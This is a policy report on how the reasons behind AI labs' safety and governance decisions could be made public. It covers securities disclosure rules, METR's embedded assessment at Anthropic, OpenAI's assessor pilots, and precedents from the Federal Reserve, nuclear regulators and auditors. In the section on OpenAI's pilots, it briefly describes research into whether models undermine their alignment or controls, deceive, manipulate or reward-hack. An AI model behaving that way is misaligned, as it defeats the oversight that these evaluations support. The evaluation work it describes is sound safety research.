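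Under the item, if a chief executive retires, resigns or loses the job, the company must disclose the departure and its date, and doesn't have to give a reason. But if a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices", and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must briefly describe the circumstances it believes caused the departure. The same applies when a company removes a director for cause.

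If a departing director has written to the company about why she is leaving, the company must also file her letter. It must show her its own account no later than the day it files that account, and give her the chance to state in writing whether she agrees. It must then file her reply within two business days of receiving it. Among the instruments discussed here, this is the only one that requires a company to file a dissenter's own words as well as its own account.

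If Item 5.02 had applied to OpenAI's board in November 2023, it could have required more disclosure about directors' departures than about Altman's dismissal as chief executive. For the dismissal, the company could have filed only a name and a date, which is less than the board actually published. Altman was also a director, so removing him from the board "for cause" would have required a description of the circumstances, but the directors might have avoided this by not calling the removal "for cause". When Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board a few days later, the company might have had to describe their disagreement with it and file anything they had written about it. The public could then have read Toner's version that November instead of the following May. OpenAI might have replied that the three left under a settlement and not because of a disagreement. Toner could have disputed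 that in a letter, which the company would also have had to file.

The rule fails when a director leaves without voicing her disagreement. She may want another board seat, or her lawyer may advise her to cite family reasons. Companies routinely state in these filings that the departure did not result from any disagreement. That statement is some evidence, because investors can sue if it is false. The rule requires no filing when a director loses an argument about safety but stays on the board.

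The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board but aren't directors themselves, so a trustee's resignation in protest would apparently not trigger Item 5.02. A head of safety's resignation wouldn't either, unless the company counted that person among its most senior officers. OpenAI is still private and doesn't file Form 8-K, which contains Item 5.02. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, does file it, but Item 5.02 covers Alphabet's own directors and officers, not everyone who runs a subsidiary.

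Item 5.02 and the state laws therefore cover different parts of a lab's decisions and leave some parts uncovered. An outsider may learn a released model's risk results from one document and the reason for a director's resignation from another. If the director resigned over a model that the company never released, the 8-K might be the only public document that connects the resignation to the model.

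### METR at Anthropic

Outside assessors can in principle see things that no law makes a lab publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised employee-like access for a team that would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess both how Anthropic trains its models and the finished products. He compared the team to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks.

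Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR publishes its own results and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

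Amodei's promise could let METR learn something about Anthropic's governance. Checking whether Anthropic has kept a commitment means checking what its leaders did, and a team working in the building may hear that a test finished late or that somebody objected. But Anthropic describes the assessors' task as sharing "evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks involved in building our models". That task is to study risk, and it falls well short of a right to find out how the board voted. "Employee-like" also implies a limit, since most employees of a large company never see its board minutes.

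METR's first big report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits.

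For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than the word "narrow" suggests. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could still share its main conclusions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence matters because the figures are sensitive to interpretation. The estimated speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, but it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings, so it might not have settled the question.

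Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Releasing such information would cost Anthropic money and, in Anthropic's view, make AI development more dangerous. So the public can't tell from the redactions, or from OpenAI's omissions from its GPT-4 report, which concern mattered more.

Allowing METR to disclose that information was redacted, and whether its findings depended on that information, still makes a large difference. Without that disclosure, readers might have taken the published evidence for the whole case. It also lets them compare assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that apart from a few noted exceptions, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The later study concerned the speed of a company's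 research, and information about that is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about whether the company's models misbehave.

### What the published reports reveal about decisions

METR's reports come closest to examining a lab's decisions when they check its judgement about its own thresholds. On the same day in November, METR published a second document on Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

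Thresholds are supposed to determine what a lab does next, so if reasonable experts could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached one, its leaders had room to choose. METR could say that experts might disagree because it had read a private version of the risk report and other internal data. Its review gives useful information about the grounds for the decision, but it doesn't establish why the company's leaders judged the evidence as they did. They may have weighed it differently in good faith, or they may have preferred the answer that created less work, and the test results would be the same in either case.

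An earlier review was better documented. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research, and in May published both its original review and an updated one. An appendix explained the review process and the differences between the two versions. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines that the update anticipated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had seen beyond the public text: five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers could therefore see which of METR's views had changed after Anthropic responded, but not the argument inside Anthropic.

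An incident investigation is more likely than a risk assessment to reconstruct how a decision was made, because it follows events in order and can draw on dated messages. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on it, describes its approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). METR included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code, and aimed to give readers enough evidence to interpret the incident themselves.

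Cotra thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove, so an assessor who only announces that a claim is correct adds little. Published evidence also lets other scientists judge the assessor. Otherwise, a lab could invite a friendly organisation to investigate and receive a clean verdict, and the public couldn't tell whether the investigation was any good.

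The November assessment of Anthropic shows how hard that standard is to meet once redactions begin. It is also a standard for scientific questions. Cotra's approach can reveal how well a lab's monitoring works or what staff knew on a certain date. It may not reveal a motive even if the lab redacts nothing, because there may be no evidence to publish.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November are narrower. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI says the shared purpose is to evaluate how its models behave, how well its safeguards work and how it monitors them. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms also set procedures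 for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the pilots whose size has been published. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will ask whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted).

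If these projects succeed, the public will know much more about the evidence behind OpenAI's safety decisions. Transluce might find, for instance, that an alignment test misses most deception. Anyone who later read that OpenAI had relied on that test would know that the result was weak evidence. But the assessors' questions are about models and tests, so Apollo could answer all four of its questions without learning why Altman had stopped a training run or whether the Safety and Security Committee had asked him to.

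The change from Altman's promise to the pilots is a governance decision with no clear stated reason. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilots much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the programme didn't meet the promise. OpenAI had linked the programme to a different commitment, under a White House agreement on superintelligence, and didn't mention what Altman had said in September. Mowshowitz suspected a retreat but hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access. Short, limited pilots are consistent with either reading, so what OpenAI offers when they end will be better evidence.

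Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers a great deal. Suppose one lab in five is hiding a serious failure, and an assessor with wide access would find it 80% of the time, while one with narrow access would find it 20% of the time. A clean report from the first assessor lowers the chance that the lab is hiding something from 20% to about 5%, but a clean report from the second lowers it only to about 17%. The two reports might be identical, so a reader who didn't know how much access the assessor had couldn't tell which figure to believe.

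### Who pays, and who can end the access

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. By contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will directly fund the evaluation work in its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet.

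Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but it has a business relationship to protect. Illinois's engrossed bill allows a lab to pay its auditor, as listed companies pay their accountants, but neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The wording doesn't make clear whether that would disqualify a firm in Accenture's position, and Illinois will have to decide how strict to be.

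The critic SE Gyges thinks money is only part of the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges doubts that an accountant with comparable ties could legally audit a client, and rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because a bank can't make its supervisor leave.

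METR's conduct so far answers part of Gyges's objection. An assessor that feared losing its access might have kept quiet about the redactions or agreed with Anthropic about the threshold, and METR did neither. Anthropic would also lose some credibility by ending the arrangement after Amodei praised it so publicly. But the objection concerns a worse dispute than any so far. If METR found that Anthropic's leaders had misled the public about why they withheld a model, the company would have much more to lose by letting METR stay, and the public might learn only that a project had ended.

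Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, so OpenAI could decline to renew them without having to revoke anything. Listed companies have less freedom with their financial auditors. When one changes its accounting firm, Item 4.01 of Form 8-K requires it to disclose certain recent disagreements, and the outgoing firm must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. No such rule covers the people who assess a lab's models, so whether an assessor can explain why it left depends on the terms it negotiated at the start.

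The table compares the main instruments. The Illinois row follows the engrossed bill.

| Instrument | Facts, grounds or reasons? | Who receives it | What can the lab withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 release report | Facts and some grounds, for releases only | The public | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with an explanation |
| SB 53 framework change | A justification, which may not be the reason | The public | The same |
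| State incident reports | Facts | State officials; in California, the public gets anonymised totals | Internal deliberations, which the reports needn't cover |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Facts and grounds; a rationale for material deviations | The auditor in full; officials and the public with redactions | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with an explanation |
| EU model report | Grounds for going ahead | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | From the public, commercial and security-sensitive details |
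| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | The disagreement behind a director's exit; only the fact and date of a chief executive's | The public | Why it dismissed its chief executive |
| METR at Anthropic | Facts and grounds concerning risk | METR; the public with redactions | In the November assessment, any non-public information |
| OpenAI's pilots | Facts and grounds within an agreed scope | The four assessors; the public with redactions and possible delays | Confidential information and anything outside the scope |

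## How do other institutions publish disagreements about confidential matters?

Like AI labs, central banks, regulators and auditors argue over evidence that they can't fully publish. They have done so for decades, and some have rules about who may object, who writes the objection down and when the public can read it. At the US Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), people object to their own institution's decisions, while auditors, drug reviewers and bank examiners find fault with a company whose private records they have seen.

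| Arrangement | Who can object | Who records it | What the public gets, and when | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interest rate decisions | 12 members by vote; all 19 in discussion | The objector's vote; a secretariat for the discussion | Votes the same day, minutes after three weeks, transcripts after about five years | A little confidential information about foreign officials, businesses and individuals |
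| US nuclear regulation | NRC staff; also contractors, once a position is settled | The objector, in writing | Some files, at no fixed time | Whatever freedom of information law exempts |
| Departing UK auditors | The auditor | The auditor | A statement of reasons, within about a month | The whole statement, if a court blocks it |
| US drug refusals | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA | The refusal letter, promptly under a 2025 policy | Trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details |
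| US bank examination | The examiners | The examiners | Usually nothing | The examination report |

### The Federal Reserve's votes, minutes and transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. The Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks all join the discussion, but only 12 of them vote at any one meeting. The committee announces its decision and the votes right after the meeting. The minutes, published three weeks later, explain the reasoning and describe the debate without identifying who said what, as Federal Reserve History notes.

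The transcripts do name the speakers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, a secretariat prepares each transcript from an audio recording soon after the meeting, and participants have several weeks to check it. The Fed deletes a very small amount of information received in confidence and leaves a gap in the text so readers can see where.

The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* justifies the delay of about five years in releasing transcripts as a way to help participants speak candidly. The few other large central banks that release transcripts wait longer: eight years at the Bank of England, 10 at the Bank of Japan and 20 at the European Central Bank. The Fed releases a whole calendar year at once, so much of the material is about six years old when it appears, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of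 Accountability* points out.

The Federal Open Market Committee's votes make it look far more united than it is. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compares what members said in transcripts from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman with how they voted. The official dissent rate was 7.5%, but members disagreed about short-term interest rates roughly 30% of the time in discussion. A member who would have preferred a slightly different rate may not think it worth a public dissent, especially since investors react. *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets* (Madeira and Madeira, 2018) found that stock prices rise after the announcement of a unanimous vote and fall when somebody dissents.

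### Objections inside the nuclear regulator

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can object before a decision is final. An employee who helps write or review a document can file an objection called a non-concurrence. According to the NRC's instructions, she describes her objection on a form, can ask for a response, and can attach the form to the draft as it moves up the management chain. This makes it hard for the managers who approve the document to claim they weren't told about the objection.

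Once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has settled its position on a technical, legal or policy question, an employee or contractor who still disagrees can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Under the NRC's directive on these opinions, employees can also take a safety concern to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

These procedures exist mainly to improve the agency's decisions and secondarily to inform the public, but outsiders can obtain files under freedom of information law. In April 2010, the NRC (2010) released papers on an opinion filed 18 months earlier. The opinion challenged how the agency was closing the long-running safety issue of whether debris from an accident could clog a reactor's emergency cooling system. The package included the opinion and managers' messages about accepting it for review, so a reader could follow the objection and what managers did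 with it.

Staff don't seem to use the non-concurrence process lightly. A chart from the NRC shows no more than about 25 filings in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with thousands of employees. Delay is a more common complaint. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that the NRC keep speeding up its handling of Differing Professional Opinions and develop "off-ramps" for settling them without escalation. That would save time, but an objection that a manager settles informally may leave no record for outsiders to read.

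### When an outsider finds fault with a company

The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires any auditor who leaves a "public interest company", such as a listed company or a bank, to send the company a statement of reasons, whether the auditor resigned, was dismissed or reached the end of a term. Auditors of other companies can skip the statement in some routine cases.

Under the Act, as reproduced by the legal reference service Better Regulation, the company then has 14 days to either send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts or apply to a court. The court can block the statement if the auditor is using it to get needless publicity for something defamatory. Under the next section, if the auditor hears of no court application within 21 days, he has seven more days to send a copy to the public registrar. He must also send a copy to the audit authority at the outset, and failing to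 do so is an offence.

Under the previous law, departing auditors had to make a statement only if they thought there was something to report, as the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain. Making one therefore amounted to an accusation. Now that every departing auditor of a listed company has to give reasons, an auditor with a complaint can say that the law required a statement. But the reasons can be bland, and ICAEW's *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements*, advice from the accountants' professional body, suggests that many are.

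Researchers can compare the FDA's refusal letters with drug companies' public announcements, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for AI labs. When the FDA declines to approve a drug as submitted, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies it found. Until 2025 it seldom published these letters, so investors and doctors mostly had to rely on what the company chose to announce. FDA researchers compared the letters with the announcements in 2015. According to HealthDay's *FDA publishes full texts of response letters to drug applications*, the announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the agency had asked for another clinical trial, companies failed to mention it 40% of the time.

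In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 letters online and called it "radical transparency". *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) questioned that description because all of the letters concerned drugs that the agency later approved and most were already public. The important change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reported that the agency also promised to publish new letters promptly.

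The FDA redacts its complete response letters itself. Hogan Lovells warned in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* that it knew of no company the agency had asked to check that all trade secrets were removed. Others might worry that the FDA redacts too much, since BioPharma Dive found large portions missing from a few of the first letters.

Bank examiners publish the least of these institutions, although they have the most access to confidential information. They can look at a bank's most sensitive records at any time during an examination, but US regulations class their reports as confidential supervisory information (eCFR). Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* explains that a bank can show a report to its accountants and lawyers under certain conditions, while most other outsiders have to apply to the Federal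 Reserve's general counsel for access.

The Federal Reserve's board can still publish such information, under a rule that CustomsMobile (2020) reproduces. It did so in April 2023, when it released supervisory letters to Silicon Valley Bank and a review of what its examiners had missed before the bank collapsed. The public could then judge the bank and its supervisors, but only after the failure. Anthropic's embedded assessors, whom Amodei likened to bank supervisors, have much more freedom to publish what they find.

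### What happened when the Fed's debates went public

The Federal Reserve recorded its rate-setting meetings from the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members thought the staff erased the tapes afterwards. The staff did erase them, but first typed up transcripts and kept those on file. Most members learned of this archive in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and later extended the policy to new ones. Economists therefore have records of the same people arguing before and after they knew that their words would be published.

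Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan's proposals. Their 2004 version of the paper, which has the same title, found this for proposals on both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning about future changes.

A later study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), estimates the size of the effect using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. It counts a member as disagreeing if the rate she recommended differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, allowing for economic conditions, the rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and 4 for regional presidents.

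A fall in disagreement could still have had another cause, such as a calmer economy. To account for this, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared members with different amounts of central banking experience. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make than veterans, so publication should affect them more, while the economy is the same for both. The study covered the 19 members serving when the news broke, over the four years before and after it. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to sort the text into topics.

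They also analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first give their views of the economy, which they have prepared over several weeks, and then discuss interest rates, where they have to react to the chairman's proposal on the spot. The table gives the main results. The last column shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before 1993.

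| | Average change | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with the chairman | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers came better prepared to the economic discussion, bringing more data and covering a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. In the policy discussion they asked fewer questions, kept to the topics their colleagues were discussing, and were slightly less likely to disagree. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, these differences mostly vanished, so they probably weren't part of an older trend. The result on disagreement is the most fragile. It lost statistical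 significance when they used a more detailed set of topics, and Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

Hansen and colleagues tested whether better preparation outweighed conformity by measuring how much the topics a member raised came up later in other people's remarks. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to that of veterans, depending on the method. This suggests that newcomers had more to contribute, though a newcomer who had learned to guess what the chairman would want to discuss might also score well. Hansen and colleagues don't conclude that monetary policy improved.

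Iaryczower and colleagues think publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though less likely in booms. In their model, the overall improvement came mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. The estimate depends on the model's account of the right policy, which is much harder to establish than how many questions people asked.

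Members can also debate where they aren't recorded. Calomiris (2020) argues that they negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and notes that governors cast only four of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. Over the longer period from 1957 to 2013, they cast nearly half. Governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, and Greenspan used to visit them one by one in the week before a meeting. Private negotiation with governors can't explain the changes among newcomers, since those results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out. But it may well explain why the governors' public votes became so uninformative.

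The Bank of England's committee debates freely on one day and reads out prepared positions on another. As a compromise, the bank committed in 2015 to publishing transcripts of only the prepared positions. The public will learn what each member concluded and why, and members can still raise half-formed ideas without having to defend them years later.

### Why seeing the decision can be worse than seeing the result

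*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) offers a theory of how publication can make an expert's advice worse. Prat finds that information about what the expert did can hurt the people she works for, but information about how it turned out cannot. When they can see what she did, she may do whatever a capable person would be expected to do, even if her own evidence points the other way.

Suppose an adviser has to say whether a model is safe to release, and 70% of such models are safe. Half of advisers are experts whose tests are always right. The other half have tests no better than a coin toss, and no adviser knows which kind she is. If her tests indicate danger, there is a 56% chance that the model is dangerous, so she should warn the lab.

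Now suppose the public sees her advice but never learns whether it was correct. If advisers followed their tests, experts would warn against 30% of models and non-experts against 50%. A warning would therefore lower the public's estimate of the chance that she is an expert from 50% to 38%, while calling the model safe would raise it to 58%. If she cares only about her reputation, she will call every model safe. Her advice will then be right 70% of the time, compared with 75% if she had followed her tests, and the public will have no way to tell experts from non-experts.

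If the public learns whether her advice proved right, she does best by following her tests. When they point to danger, a warning will be right 56% of the time and reassurance only 44%. In this example, publishing her advice too does no harm if the result is published with it. That is another argument for the Fed's five-year delay, because by the time people can read who wanted higher rates, they know what happened to inflation.

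The result of an AI lab's decision is often unknown. Outsiders may eventually see whether a released model causes harm, but nobody finds out what would have happened if a withheld model had been released, so the people who voted to withhold it can never be proved right. Publishing directors' names could therefore push them towards whatever the public expects of a sensible director, which might be caution or speed, depending on whose opinion they care about.

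The theory does not fit everyone. Hansen and colleagues point out that people who already know how good they are may exaggerate their disagreement to look confident. A famous AI researcher on a lab's board might be more tempted to do that than to conform.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

Like the Fed's committee, the boards and safety committees of AI labs are small groups that judge uncertain evidence, some of which they have to keep secret. If OpenAI's board had followed the Fed's timetable in November 2023, it would have published minutes that didn't name the speakers on 8 December. But leaving out names protects people much better on a committee of 19 than on a board of six. If the minutes had said that "one member described repeated false statements about safety reviews", readers would have had very few people to choose from when guessing who it was.

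The transcript would be due around the start of 2029, more than five years after the dismissal. The jury in Musk's lawsuit heard Murati's testimony 29 months after it. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, so a delay that long would be more than enough to protect most technical secrets. But the transcript would also come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the same executives with the next model.

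The Fed has no competitor that could copy its forecasts and take its customers. The FDA's letters are a closer precedent because drug companies do have competitors. But those companies usually hold patents on their products, so a rival that reads about a failed trial still can't sell the drug. Much of a lab's advantage lies in methods that it protects only by keeping them secret. A drug company also has to apply to the FDA, so the letter refusing a drug comes from an agency with no stake in it. When a lab decides to hold back its own model, the only account of the reasons comes from the lab.

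Dissent is also safer in these institutions. A full term as a Fed governor lasts 14 years, NRC staff are federal employees, and an auditor who falls out with one company usually has other clients. A researcher at a lab may have most of her savings in its shares and can lose her job at short notice, so she might never use a form like the NRC's. Outsiders could then wrongly conclude from an empty file that everyone had agreed.

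Most of these arrangements also depend on an established routine. The Fed's committee meets eight times a year with an agenda, and an NRC employee objects to a draft that is already circulating. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives the company's releases a similar routine. It is harder to see where an objection would fit into the process when a lab stops a training run overnight, or when four directors decide to dismiss a chief executive before he finds out.

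## Which rules would make a safety dispute readable without exposing secrets?

Someone who has to stop a training run quickly has no time to consult a committee, but can write down the reasons soon afterward. Most designs for making a safety dispute easier to follow start with a record like this. They differ in who reads it, how soon, and how much of it those readers see.

### A statement of reasons

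A statement of reasons is a short public document about what a decision was based on and what its writers left out. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a similar record. Before acting, a lab would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The lab would add the outcome later. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. The procedure below builds on that proposal and adds questions about alternatives and decisive reasons, which are this report's own synthesis.

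1. The lab publishes a list of decisions that require a statement. The list might include dismissing a chief executive or a head of safety, withholding a finished model, pausing training, turning away an outside assessor, and changing the safety framework.
2. Before acting, or within a day in an emergency, the people deciding write down the options they considered.
3. They answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to two questions. Would they have decided differently without the safety concern? Would the safety concern have been enough by itself?
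4. They list what they are withholding, why, and until when.
5. The lab publishes the statement within a week.

The two answers separate situations that a press release can easily blur.

| Different without the safety concern? | Safety concern enough by itself? | What the answers mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safety settled the decision |
| No | Yes | Safety was enough, and so were the other reasons |
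| Yes | No | The decision needed safety and something else together |
| No | No | The other reasons were enough, and safety wasn't |

A lab could answer "yes" to both questions every time just for show. It would face no immediate consequences, but a later reader could check each answer against dated forecasts and messages. Lawyers worried about lawsuits would probably push the lab towards "unsure". An honest "unsure" is still worth publishing, and it is more informative than a statement that mentions only the danger.

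A board that dismisses someone could say publicly whether doubts about safety information were among its reasons, and share the specific incidents only with people who agree to keep them confidential. Even this limited disclosure might provoke a defamation suit.

When a lab changes its safety framework, the statement should also list every change, because even a sincere justification can cover only a few of them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of labs' frameworks and compared the changes with each developer's own account. For 64% of the material changes, the developer didn't tell readers what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the developer didn't even mention the general type of commitment involved. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left these unannounced more often than improvements (70% against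 52%).

A language model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently, so the exact figures may be off. But the remedy would take little work. Zhu points out that California and the EU already require developers to justify changes, and argues that they should also require a list of them. Anthropic's marked-up copy of one small revision showed all five material changes, while only three were clear from the rest of its account. A weaker text doesn't prove weaker practice, because a lab may simplify its document while tightening what it does, so Stelling and colleagues favour change logs that include the rationale.

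### A recorded right to object

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government project to build artificial general intelligence should have a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, open to contractors as well as employees. A private lab might be able to use a similar procedure.

1. Directors and designated safety staff see the draft decision and can file an objection.
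2. Whoever is deciding answers each objection in writing before going ahead, or within a week in an emergency.
3. An objector who finds the answer inadequate can appeal to a panel that includes outsiders.
4. The lab publishes how many people objected, what the objections were about, and how it resolved them.

*Who Can Say No?* would give objectors' names only to the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it. But the name of anyone who overrode a warning would be in the record.

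*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological dangers, includes an invented example of what a lab could publish. In it, three of the eight core members of a safety team disagree with a model's risk rating, and one of them wants four to six more weeks of testing before release. A panel of three outside experts spends three days on the dispute and backs the majority by two to one, but calls the minority's concerns "technically sound and requiring some redress". The lab sends both positions to the British and American government testing bodies. A reader would understand the disagreement fairly well without learning anything useful for making a weapon.

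On a board as small as OpenAI's was in November 2023, even the number of objectors could reveal who objected, so the lab might have to publish only that somebody did. Publishing more could also make people less willing to speak, as it apparently did with newcomers at the Federal Reserve. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using existing dissent channels, and that retaliation sometimes happens even where agencies forbid it.

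A right to object helps when managers move a discussion off paper. If they settle everything by telephone, there may be no minutes, but an employee who disagrees can still write and file her own account. The right is less useful when the decision has to be a surprise. The four directors who dismissed Altman could hardly have shown him a draft of the decision first, so he and Brockman would have had to object afterwards.

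### A written report after an investigation

OpenAI's board received WilmerHale's findings in briefings, so later readers have only a short summary. A rule could require every investigation of a lab's leaders to end in a written report, with a version that can be published. The procedure below is this report's own synthesis.

1. Before the investigation starts, the board publishes the questions that the investigators must answer and the names of the people who appointed them.
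2. A fact-finder reports on what happened. Separate lawyers advise the company on its legal position.
3. The fact-finder answers each question with "established", "not established" or "could not determine".
4. The person under investigation sees the findings and can add a reply.
5. The board publishes a version without witnesses' names within 30 days and keeps the full report for its successors.

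One question in December 2023 might have been, "Did the chief executive give the board inaccurate information about safety reviews?" The public would have learned more from any of the three answers than from the phrase "did not mandate removal".

The board would choose this procedure before knowing whether the findings would embarrass it. Because the company controls its own legal privilege, a board that chose afterwards could publish a favourable report and withhold an unfavourable one.

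Separating the fact-finder from the lawyers should let the company publish the facts with less risk to its legal advice. But a court may then be more willing to give the fact-finder's notes to someone suing the company. Witnesses who know this may say less, and the company could lose a lawsuit it would otherwise have won. Careful drafting can reduce that risk but not remove it, so a board that adopts the rule accepts some legal risk to make the company's account more believable.

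### Different versions for different readers

Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a summary, while regulators or vetted reviewers get the details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes this for models that labs use for their own research and engineering. A lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes something similar for audits. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and others would receive a summary or a redacted copy. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the lab under a strict confidentiality agreement.

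A governance decision could follow the same pattern:

1. The lab publishes a cover sheet with the date, the decision, who made it, whether anyone objected, and what it is withholding.
2. A regulator or vetted reviewer receives the evidence and can ask questions.
3. Each withheld item has an expiry date. A custodian releases it on that date unless the lab publishes a reason for an extension.

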